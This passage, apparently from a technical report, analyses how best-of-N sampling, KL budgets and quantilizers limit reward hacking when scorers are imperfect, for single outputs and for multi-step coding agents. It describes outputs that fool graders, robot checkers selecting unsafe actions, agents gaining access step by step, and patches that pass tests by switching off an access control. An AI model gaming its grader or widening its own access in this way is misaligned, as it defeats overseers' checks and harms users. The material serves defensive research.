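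The scorer's errors also vary between prompts. Suppose that on half of a coding assistant's prompts, one output in 25 fools the grader, and on the other half, one in 2,500 does. Honest outputs are the same as in the one-in-100 example.

| N | True quality, 1 in 25 fools the grader | True quality, 1 in 2,500 fools the grader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.832 | 0.756 |
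| 7 | 0.658 | 0.873 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.945 | 0.683 |
| 50 | 0.127 | 0.961 | 0.544 |

The best single setting is N = 7, with an average of 0.765. Using 5 for the first group and 50 for the second would raise the average to 0.820. At N = 20, the average is well above that of a single sample, but users in the first group are worse off than with a single sample. Safe Improvement would not detect this harm, since it protects only the average. Separate curves for each type of task would reveal it, as long as every group has enough labels.

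*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) already varies the number of samples by prompt, dividing a fixed number among a batch of prompts to maximize the total reward score. This makes better use of computing if the score is accurate. Otherwise, the method may give extra samples to prompts where the score is rising because of its errors, so each prompt still needs a cap based on labelled quality.

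## Setting the limits when few outcomes can be labelled

Calibration takes hundreds of labelled outcomes, and many developers can label only a few dozen. A possible substitute is to use theoretical formulas that derive the best sample count, N, or divergence budget from facts about the scorer and the reference policy. These formulas show how the limits should change as scorers improve, but they don't give a number that a developer could safely adopt.

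### A formula for the best N

Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N falls short, in average true quality, of any target policy the developer would like to match. For quality between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

ε² is the scorer's mean squared error and C is 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, as in the bound for InferenceTimePessimism. A target that picks at random from the best tenth of the reference policy's outputs has C = 10.

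The first term reflects the risk that N draws contain nothing as good as the target's outputs. The second comes from the density ratio. Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error to at most N·ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that. The two terms balance when N is about

(C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3).

With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, this gives N = 38, though the unknown constant could change that severalfold. The guarantee at that setting is also uninformative, because its two terms are 0.61 each, which puts the bound at 1.2 when the largest possible shortfall is 1. If ε is 0.01, the formula gives N = 277 and a bound of 0.33, but few learned scorers are likely to have a typical error as small as 1% of the scale.

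The one-in-100 example provides a check. Its scorer has an ε of exactly 0.1, and true quality peaks at 0.822 when N is 9 or 10.

| Target picks at random from | C | N from the formula | True quality at that N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best half | 2 | 13 | 0.815 |
| The best tenth | 10 | 38 | 0.665 |
| The best hundredth | 100 | 174 | 0.173 |

A more ambitious target pushes N up, and a developer without labels has no way to tell which target suits the scorer.

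The formula changes when outputs are either right or wrong. A target that returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, makes each one more likely by the same factor, one divided by the pass rate. The first term then shrinks exponentially as N grows, and the best N is about C·log(1/ε). With a pass rate of 10% and ε = 0.1, the best N is 23 instead of 38.

Both versions require ε, which measures disagreement with true quality, so estimating it takes labels. Huang and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for a single prompt. They also prove that the loss in the second term can occur, because for any large enough N, some scorer with error ε makes best-of-N lose about √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Other rules, such as InferenceTimePessimism, do better in the worst case, but with C = 16 and ε = 0.1, no selection rule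 can guarantee a shortfall below 0.1.

### A different verdict under win rates

Sriraman and Block measure quality by win rate against the reference policy. If ε now stands for the scorer's *pairwise error*, the share of pairs of reference outputs that it ranks wrongly, best-of-N falls short of a target policy by at most a constant times

N·ε·log(1/ε) + (the target's excess over N/log(1/ε)).

The excess is the same quantity as in the bound for their top-fraction rule, measured here from a cap of N/log(1/ε).

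For a scorer that gets 1% of pairs wrong, the first term at N = 16 is already 16 × 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.74. A single sample has a win rate of 0.5, so no policy can gain more than 0.5. Even with a scorer this accurate, the bound can't rule out that best-of-16 is worse than a single sample. If the hidden constants are 1, the highest win rate the bound can guarantee at this error rate is 0.35, at N = 7. It can guarantee more than 0.5 only if the scorer misjudges fewer than about 0.4% of pairs.

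The bound is more useful as a guide to how N should scale. In the one-in-100 example, the scorer misjudges a pair whenever exactly one of the two outputs is a fooling output, which happens about 2% of the time, so ε is about 0.02. With constants of 1 and the target that gives the best guarantee, the bound gives N = 1/√(2ε), or about 5. True quality at N = 5 is 0.79, not far below the peak. The N that maximizes true quality is twice as large, but it also varies as one over the square root of the fooling rate.

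Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound that applies to every rule that can only draw samples and score them. In some cases, any such rule falls short by at least a constant times the smallest value that

M·ε + (the target's excess over M)

takes for any M. Best-of-N with the right N matches this apart from a logarithmic factor, so no other rule can do much better in the worst case. The proof takes a small set of outputs that the rule rarely returns and raises their true quality without changing their scores. A target policy that favours those outputs then wins, and the rule cannot find them because it has only the scores to go on.

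Huang and colleagues judged best-of-N less favourably because they measured average true quality. Their worst cases involve outputs that are very rare under the reference policy but differ greatly in value. Such outputs can change an average a lot but barely affect a win rate, which counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. For example, a patch that deletes the user's files and a patch that is slightly clumsy each lose one comparison. The two results are therefore compatible. Win rates suit questions of taste, where most failures are about equally bad, while average quality is the better measure if a few failures are much worse than the rest. The two measures agree when outputs are only right or wrong.

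### How the budget should grow with training data

A developer who trained a reward model may not know its error but does know how many human comparisons went into it. Aouad and colleagues work out how much selection a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true quality of responses is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all possible responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no selection rule can raise average true quality by more than

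σ√(2·min{K, log(1+2pM)}).

The K part is the limit on moving a thin-tailed average that Mroueh also derived. The data part follows from counting:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt.
2. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The most a rule can do is find the best of about 2pM bell-shaped values, which lies roughly √(2·log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

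The following construction achieves gains of this order. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among √(2M) responses and so rank them all. About p√(2M) of the ranked responses are relevant to a given prompt, and a scorer built from the ranking achieves a gain of at least cσ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}), where c is a constant and is the only part of the bound that changes if the comparisons are noisy.

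Both expressions stop growing beyond a certain K. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). They warn that a slower increase wastes some of the data and a faster one risks overoptimization. The theorem predicts a plateau rather than a fall because it assumes the best possible use of the data. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, the recommendation means raising N in proportion to M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify ten times as many samples by the upper bound, or about three times as many by the lower bound.

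The researchers tested how the achievable gain depends on M. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality, and trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons of response pairs. They then used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the largest gain in true quality at any N.

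For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line explained at least 94.7% of the variation in every setting, including with larger proxies, with the tilted policy in place of best-of-N, and with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. A line in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

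These fits support the predicted size of the gain more than the advice about K. The researchers found each peak using the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, which a developer without labels doesn't have. The fits also don't test whether the best N grows in proportion to M. The larger datasets covered more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so their benefit may come partly from the variety of prompts. The assumption that true quality is bell-shaped seems less important than it looks, because the predicted curve fitted even though quality was skewed on four sample prompts.

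To set a limit with the rule, a developer would need a value for p, a simplified measure of how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The next table applies both bounds to M = 300,000.

| Assumed overlap p | N from the lower bound | N from the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No bound | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 210 | 160,000 |

Even if p were known to be 0.01, N could be anywhere from 20 to 16,000. A developer who has already calibrated N once can use the rule to work out roughly how to adjust it after collecting more comparisons, but can't use it to choose the first value. The rule also doesn't apply to a test suite or to a general language model acting as judge, because neither has a comparison count to use for M.

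### What the scores alone can reveal

Some methods try to find the point where further optimization becomes harmful by using only unlabelled scores. One such method uses several judges and stops when they disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this can't detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long patches by the same amount, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if long patches were that much better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as hidden tests or a person's review.

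Averaging more judges doesn't remove the error they share. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges can do better than two independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a panel overrates the candidate it selects. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement, apart from any constant offset, is at most √(2·log N) standard deviations of the panel's average error. That is 1.7 standard deviations at N = 4 and 2.9 at N = 64. The bound grows reassuringly slowly with N, but measuring the standard deviation requires labels, and the assumption about tails excludes the errors that cause the worst failures.

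Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, correct answers tend to win small batches and wrong ones win large batches. For bell-shaped scores, the crossover comes at about

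N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

As samples arrive, the program fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops sampling when the other curve is wider and N has passed the estimated crossover.

The researchers tested the rule on stored answers to mathematics and programming problems. With a reward model that was often overoptimized, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy fell, and used fewer samples. On the datasets where accuracy kept rising, it was no more accurate than best-of-N.

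However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover is at N = 259 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, and at N = 23 when it is 1.4. A few dozen scores can't reliably distinguish 1.3 from 1.4. The rule also never stops before 32 samples, because the underlying approximation is poor for small batches, so it can't enforce a cap below 32. And if wrong answers that the scorer overrates form a separate high-scoring cluster, as in the one-in-100 example, the program may treat that cluster as the correct answers.

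*Best-of-Tails* needs no labels either, but the very high scores that make it more cautious can come from excellent answers as well as from errors. Yano and colleagues show that best-of-N can keep improving when scores are heavy-tailed, if the scores of correct answers have a heavier tail than those of incorrect ones.

### A cautious default

N = 4 is a reasonable default when the scorer is a reward model or a judge model. It gives much of the benefit of selection and tolerates a far worse scorer than larger values do. The next table shows how the results of the earlier example change with the number of outputs that fool the scorer.

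| N | True quality if 1 in 10 fools the scorer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Beats a single draw if fewer than this many fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.500 | – |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.768 | 0.797 | 1 in 7 |
| 16 | 0.174 | 0.801 | 0.926 | 1 in 24 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.518 | 0.924 | 1 in 93 |

Choosing 4 samples instead of 16 loses 0.13 of true quality if the scorer is good, while choosing 16 instead of 4 loses 0.35 if it is bad. A developer who doesn't know whether the scorer is good therefore risks more by choosing 16. The default of 4 also keeps any rare harmful output to at most four times its usual rate, regardless of the scorer.

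An average that improves with N is weak evidence for raising N further, because results on some tasks can get worse while the average rises. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, researchers added deliberate errors to the checker that chose a robot's actions. Across all 60 tasks, the share of runs completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. But when the task was to hand over a soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. When the task was to place a banana, the share of runs that broke a safety rule rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. The researchers chose these two tasks to illustrate the problem and ran each setting only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

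The harm arises when the robot chooses an unsafe action that the checker has rated safe. With one type of checker error, this happened in 95 decisions when the robot had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. A safety filter based on the same checker would have let all of these actions through.

The case for a low default is weaker for some scorers. The failures that Gui and colleagues found on public data were rare and confined to programming. They still advise against extrapolating a rising curve past the largest N tested, and a developer with no labels has no curve. If the scorer is a pass-or-fail check that passes good outputs more often than bad ones, and the developer picks at random among those that pass, accuracy doesn't fall as N grows. The developer should then base the cap on the measured rate of harmful outputs.

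Even N = 4 can be too high. Some reward models in Gui's programming test lowered accuracy from the second sample onwards, and a reference policy that has learned to please its grader may produce outputs that fool it more often than one time in seven. A few labels can catch a failure this large. The developer can take 20 prompts, generate a best-of-4 winner and a fresh ordinary sample for each, and have someone pick the better of the two blind. If selection made no difference, the winners would be preferred in 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only 2% of the time. With a perfect scorer, this would happen about 80% of the time, so a somewhat lower count doesn't prove that the scorer is bad. If the winners are preferred in about half the comparisons or fewer, the developer should go back to N = 1 until more labels are available.

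## Spreading a limit over an agent's many steps

A developer who uses best-of-8 for a coding agent must also decide whether the eight candidates are whole runs or single steps. Fixing a bug might take the agent 50 steps, such as reading a file, editing a function or running the tests. A program can let the agent finish eight runs and keep the best one, or it can draft eight candidates for each step and carry out the best. The second method can take the agent much further from the reference policy.

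### Nats add and ratios multiply

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The density ratio of a run is therefore the product of the ratios at its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

KL over whole runs = sum over all steps of the average KL at that step.

Each average covers the situations the selected agent reaches and compares its choices with what the reference policy would do there. This is why the teacher's later silences in Cohen and colleagues' experiment add almost nothing to the divergence.

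Choosing the best of 8 whole runs produces a KL divergence of at most 1.20 nats from the base model. Choosing the best of 8 candidates at each of 50 steps can produce 60 nats, and the largest density ratio rises from 8 to 8^50, or about 10^45. The divergence is often lower, because at many steps an agent has few sensible options and the candidates repeat. If every step were a choice between two equally likely actions, the total could not exceed 50 × log 2, or about 35 nats.

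A total budget of 1.20 nats allows best-of-2 at only six steps, since each uses 0.19 nats. The table compares several ways to select over a 50-step run. The last column gives the gain in standard deviations of a single step's score, assuming that step scores are independent and normally distributed and that the run's score is their sum.

| Rule | KL (nats) | Largest ratio for a whole run | Gain in total score |
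|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 over whole runs | 1.20 | 8 | 10.1 |
| Best-of-2 at three steps | 0.58 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Best-of-2 at six steps | 1.16 | 64 | 3.4 |
| Best-of-2 at each step with a 37% chance | 1.16 | 7 million | 10.4 |
| Best-of-2 at every step | 9.7 | 10^15 | 28 |
| Best-of-8 at every step | 60 | 10^45 | 71 |

Concentrating the budget on six steps wastes most of it. Under the fourth rule, a weighted coin toss at each step determines whether to select, and the gain is about the same as from best-of-8 over whole runs, at about the same KL. But the fourth rule can make some runs 7 million times as likely, so a developer who watches only the KL total would miss a large difference in how much the two rules can raise a run's probability.

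### Harms that take one step and harms that take several

Those ratios don't apply to every kind of harm. Suppose one candidate step in 1,000 ruins the run but always gets the top score. For a 50-step run, best-of-8 draws 400 candidate steps whether it selects among whole runs or at each step. Either way, the user gets a ruined run 33% of the time, compared with 5% for a single run with no selection.

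Best-of-n over whole runs limits harm more tightly than best-of-n at every step when the harm takes several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose a harmful plan needs five particular steps, each with a 1% chance under the reference policy, so that one run in 10 billion follows the plan. Best-of-8 over whole runs can raise this to at most 8 in 10 billion. With best-of-8 at every step, the probability of each step can rise to 7.7%, and the whole plan then happens in about 2.8 runs per million, roughly 28,000 times as often as under the reference policy. This can happen if the grader scores each step too highly, even if it doesn't detect the plan, for example because each step gives the agent a little more access, which makes the tests easier to pass.

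Step-level selection is attractive because small gains in per-step accuracy compound over a run. If a run has 50 steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the run, then 8% of single runs succeed. Using an exact checker to pick among eight finished runs raises the success rate to 47%. The rate rises to 88% if the checker instead picks between two candidates at every step, which also requires generating only a quarter as many steps.

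### Quantilizing actions and quantilizing plans

A quantilizer can likewise pick at random from the top fraction q of actions at each step, or from the top fraction q of whole runs. Taylor's guarantee, that no average cost rises by more than a factor of 1/q, applies to whichever it ranks. If it ranks single actions with q = 1/8, the cap on a 50-step run is again 8^50. To keep the cap at 8 for the whole run, it would have to pick from the top 96% of actions at each step.

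According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With the scores from the table above, quantilizing each action with q = 1/8 gains 1.65 standard deviations per step but gives almost no protection over the run. Quantilizing whole runs keeps the cap at 8 but gains only 0.23 standard deviations per step. Over 5,000 steps, that gain shrinks to 0.02 per step, because the total score of a long run varies little relative to its length, so the top eighth of runs looks much like the rest. As runs get longer, a whole-run quantilizer comes closer to copying the reference policy.

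Quantilizing each action is safe in one special case, when the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate decisions and no decision affects the harm from later ones. The total then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, however many decisions there are. An assistant that answers 50 unrelated questions nearly meets these conditions, but an agent whose third edit determines what its fourth command can delete does not. Commenters on AI-safety forums have warned that repeated quantilizing could produce a sequence of actions that each look human but together serve some other purpose.

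In his game experiments, Carey ranked whole policies and scored whole episodes, so the guarantee applied to complete runs. However, his Hopper agents did not follow the exact rule, because at each step they made the average of the movements their networks predicted instead of picking one at random. A language-model agent can follow the rule more closely by finishing 32 runs and returning one of the best four at random, but this requires enough compute for all 32 runs.

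### Experiments with step scorers

Most experiments on step-level selection use mathematics problems, where a step is a line or paragraph of reasoning. A *process reward model* scores an unfinished solution after each step. In *beam search*, a program keeps k partial solutions, extends each in e ways, scores all the extensions and keeps the best k. Over T steps, beam search can make a solution at most k × e^T times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Setting e = 1 gives best-of-k over whole solutions, and setting k = 1 gives best-of-e at every step.

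*LLM Post-Training (2025)*, a survey, concludes that beam search beats best-of-N on hard questions when compute is scarce, while best-of-N scales better on easy ones. Later tests have produced less favorable results for step-level search. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared the two approaches on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the process reward model built for it.

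| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 whole solutions, by final score | 72.7% |
| Best of 6 at every step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 at every step | 71.2% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.8–71.9% |
| Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |

The drop from best-of-8 to either version of best-of-N at every step was small but statistically significant, while beam search was not significantly worse. The search methods also generated considerably more text. For a ten-step solution, best-of-20 at every step can use up to 20 nats of divergence, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8 over whole solutions, so here a far larger divergence did not improve the results. At least one of the eight whole solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the scorer often failed to pick a correct solution when there was one.

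Early scores were the least reliable. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Step-level search has to use those early scores, while best-of-N can use the last one. The accuracy of best-of-N also depends on how it combines the step scores. Ranking solutions by their highest step score, for instance, lowered accuracy to 68.8%.

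Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain how such errors build up in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. A search that keeps only one partial solution cannot recover once it picks a dead end, a step from which no correct answer is reachable. If the chance of this is at least 2% at each step, at least 64% of 50-step searches fail. Drawing more candidates per step makes it more likely that a good step is among them, but also that some dead end gets an exceptionally high score. The second effect can outweigh the first when the drafting model rarely writes a good step. Keeping k partial solutions helps because the search then fails only if k dead ends outscore every good option.

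Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn this into a limit on the number of candidates. They assume that one candidate is right, that the other n − 1 are wrong, and that the scorer adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ to each. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n−1)) from luck alone, and the right one gets none. If the right candidate is truly better by Δ, the bonus cancels this lead at

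n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

| Δ/σ | Largest useful number of candidates per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 91 |

A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows far more candidates. The limit is conservative because real batches often contain several good steps and beam search keeps more than one candidate. The approximation also makes it conservative by overestimating the bonus. With ten wrong candidates, it gives 2.15σ, while the exact average is 1.54σ.

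Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using drafting models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, they kept up to four partial solutions and extended each in up to four ways, giving up to 16 candidates. The two scorers were the drafting model's own confidence in its text and a trained process reward model. The table shows accuracy in percentage points.

| Drafting model | Change with 16 candidates, scored by confidence | Change with 16 candidates, scored by process reward model |
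|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

With the trained scorer, all three models did best at the widest setting, so the experiment doesn't show where selection would start to hurt. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested wider settings, up to 48 candidates per step. Its best-trained scorer was still ahead at 48, beating a scorer trained only on final answers by 4.9% on two benchmarks. A scorer trained on rough automatic labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the width.

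Step-level search can fail even when its scores contain no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem in which beam search discards every solution with the right first step unless it keeps more than 2^(H/2−1) partial solutions, where H is the number of steps. For 50 steps, that is about 17 million. Each partial solution's score is the exact average of the tilted policy's weight, exp(λ × reward), over the ways the reference policy might finish the solution. The example is artificial, so it shows only that no fixed beam width is enough for every problem.

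Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep partial solutions that differ from one another, because similar ones probably share the same scoring errors. Their rule subtracts a penalty that grows with similarity, from 1.41B for two unrelated partial solutions to 2B for two identical ones, where B reflects how wrong the scorer might be. The method requires no retraining. It improved step-level search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods, including whole-solution selection, in 14 of 16 settings.

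The experiments compare accuracy and computing cost, not KL, so they don't show whether step-level search overoptimizes at a smaller total divergence than whole-run selection. They do suggest that whole-run selection is the safer default when the step scorer is unproven, and that a well-tested scorer can justify selecting at each step. The experiments used small models and math problems. A coding agent's early steps may be easier to check than steps in a math problem, for instance if the agent runs tests after each edit, or harder, if the faults in a design decision appear only much later.

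### Counting every candidate

Coding products may use another name for the setting that acts as N. Codex's option for up to four attempts sets N directly, and with Cursor's judge, N is the number of agents working on the same task. Neither number includes drafts that an agent writes and rejects within a run. Running many agents doesn't always involve selection. If ten agents write the same report and a judge picks one, N is 10, but if each agent researches a different question and the final report uses all their findings, N is 1 for each question.

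| What the system does | Candidates to count |
|---|---|
| Runs a task, then retries up to five times until the tests pass | Up to 6 |
| Drafts ten patches, drops seven after a quick check and ranks the other three | 10 |
| Has four agents each draft five patches and submit their best, then picks one | 20 |
| Has four agents each pick the best of five actions at ten steps, then picks one run | 4 × 5^10, or about 39 million |

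Patches that are discarded before any person or judge sees them still count, because the final patch had to pass the same selection process that removed them. The figure of 39 million in the last row is a limit on the density ratio, since drafting that many runs is impractical.

Adding KL divergences can understate the total when a system selects twice from the same outputs. If four agents each submit a best-of-16 patch and the same grader picks one, the result is best-of-64, which has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats. Adding the divergences for best-of-16 and best-of-4 gives only 2.47. The chain rule adds divergences over successive steps of a run, not over repeated selections of the same output.

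An agent that revises its draft after reading the grader's comments is no longer sampling independently from the original reference policy, so stopping at three drafts doesn't guarantee that a harmful output is at most three times as likely as under that policy. The chance of returning a harmful output is at most the sum of the drafts' own harm rates. If the first draft is harmful 0.1% of the time and two revisions are each harmful 2% of the time, the limit is 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for three independent drafts from the reference policy. Developers should measure the harm rate of revised drafts separately, and log each draft with the grader that scored it.

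If a first attempt leaves files, packages or database entries behind, the retry starts in a changed environment, where the agent's typical behaviour may differ from what the developer measured. Restoring the environment before each retry avoids this.

### Attempts that act before selection

Choosing one of eight finished runs doesn't undo what the other seven did. If 1% of runs send an unwanted email or delete shared data, running eight in parallel causes at least one such accident 7.7% of the time, even if the grader always picks a harmless run. A good grader can make harmful returned text rarer than in a single sample, but it can't reduce the risk of side effects, which grows with the number of runs.

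Step-level selection has an advantage here, because a program can draft eight commands as text and execute only one, but the grader has to judge each command before seeing what it does. Whole-run selection lets the grader see the results, but each attempt needs its own copy of the files and databases and must have no access to live accounts. The program can then apply only the chosen run's changes to the real system. Some tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier by email, can't run in a copy. For those, the developer should make a single attempt and select among drafts of each message before sending it.

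## What low limits cost

Allowing an agent only one attempt avoids the side effects of extra runs, but the agent then fails any task it would have solved only on a later try. A density-ratio cap limits the probability of correct solutions as well as harmful outputs. If the reference policy solves a task once in 200 tries, a cap of 10 allows a success rate of at most 5%, even with a perfect checker.

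With an exact checker, 10 draws solve the task 4.9% of the time, 100 draws 39% and 1,000 draws 99%.

A KL budget can be less restrictive than a limit on samples. With 100 draws, users receive a correct solution 79 times as often as with one, but the KL divergence is only 1.42 nats, close to the 1.40 nats that the standard formula gives for best-of-10. A developer who measures the divergence instead of using the formula could therefore allow 100 draws on this task within a budget of 1.5 nats. However, the same budget could also allow rare harmful outputs to become much more common.

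### What repeated sampling has gained

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming and mathematics problems, and counted the problems that at least one attempt solved, a measure usually called pass@N. Weak models gained a great deal from the extra attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of problems in the MATH benchmark with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Extra attempts didn't help where a model had practically no chance of solving a problem, and none of the Pythia models solved any problems in the CodeContests programming benchmark.

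Mathematical proofs are a cleaner test because a proof checker such as Lean rejects any invalid step. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for its own prover and several others at different sample counts. The table combines figures from the two papers.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved with fewer samples | Solved with more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
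| CodeContests (programming contests) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| MiniF2F (school-level competition proofs) | Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% with 32 | 93.0% with 2,048 |
| PutnamBench (university competition proofs) | Pythagoras-Prover | 7.1% with 32 | 13.8% with 2,048 |
| PutnamBench | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 3.3% with 32 | 7.0% with 1,024 |

A cap of 32 samples lowers Pythagoras-Prover's score on MiniF2F by about 3 percentage points but cuts the number of PutnamBench problems it solves by nearly half. The last two rows also show that a better reference policy can replace a lot of sampling. With 32 samples, Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 PutnamBench problems, one more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with 1,024. Letting a model revise its work also helps. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 problems with 32 samples and 57 when it could correct its failed proofs, but a cap has to count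 each correction as another draft.

The SWE-bench Lite result is less certain than the proof results. A patch counted as a solution if it passed the repository's own tests, so wrong patches that passed were counted as successes. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed tests of this kind.

Newer agents solve far more tasks on the first attempt, and a few extra attempts can still help. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that its coding agent resolved 61.4% of issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and substantially more when a simulated checker ranked several attempts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@N by about half on average.

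However, the agents often failed to recognize their correct attempts. Accuracy after selection was lower than pass@N in all four areas, and in some cases it fell as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 generally judged the agents' attempts less accurately than the agents themselves did. Li and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to assess solutions that follow their own approach.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from NVIDIA, gives a better result. Three agents worked in parallel on each of 400 problems from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and the same model then picked one of their answers. This recovered about 70% of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among the three. The two results may differ because the Nemotron model is newer, or because BrowseComp answers are easier to check than to find. Most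 of the available gain came with N = 3, which a low cap would allow.

### How the checker changes the price

When the checker is exact, a low cap mostly wastes ability. Incomplete tests reduce that waste, because some of the extra passing patches are wrong. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a program that submits a random passing patch, or nothing if none passes:

chance of submitting a correct patch = (a/s) × (1 − (1−s)^N).

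Here, s is the chance that a single patch passes the tests, and a is the chance that it passes and is correct. The next table applies this to the task the model solves once in 200 tries, where every correct patch passes the tests.

| Wrong patches that pass the tests | Success with N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 37.7% | 83.2% |
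| 1 in 100 | 4.7% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| 1 in 20 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Cutting the number of samples, N, from 1,000 to 10 lowers the success rate by 94 percentage points when the tests are exact, but by only 5 when they pass one wrong patch in 20. At N = 10, the quality of the tests hardly matters. Iyengar proves that false passes can lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-pass rate, so they have little effect when N is small.

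The cap also prevents some wrong submissions. If 1% of wrong patches pass, the program submits a wrong patch 9% of the time with 10 draws and 67% with 1,000. With 10 draws it usually submits nothing, so the developer knows the task still needs work.

Stroebl and colleagues found ceilings like these in real tests. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. One program turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. The wrong programs that passed also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less closely than correct programs did. People wrote these tests, and the researchers think tests written by models could make the problem worse.

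With a learned scorer, a low cap can sacrifice almost no accuracy. Brown and colleagues used majority voting and reward models to choose among Llama-3-8B's answers to MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@N rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best accuracy after selection rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so a cap of 100 would have lost less than one percentage point. If quality peaks at some sample count and then falls, a cap at the peak improves quality by preventing further sampling.

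Published pass@N figures often overstate what users lose from a low sample limit. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that pass@N describes what a model could achieve with a perfect checker, which most deployed systems don't have. The figures still matter to a developer who expects to get a better checker, since it would let them benefit from extra samples.

### Checks that miss side effects

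A checker can verify an answer exactly without checking how the agent reached it. Suppose one patch in 200 solves the task, and a fifth of the patches that solve it do so by switching off an access control. The tests pass all the patches that solve the task, and the program picks one of them at random.

| N | Solves the task safely | Solves it by switching off the access control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
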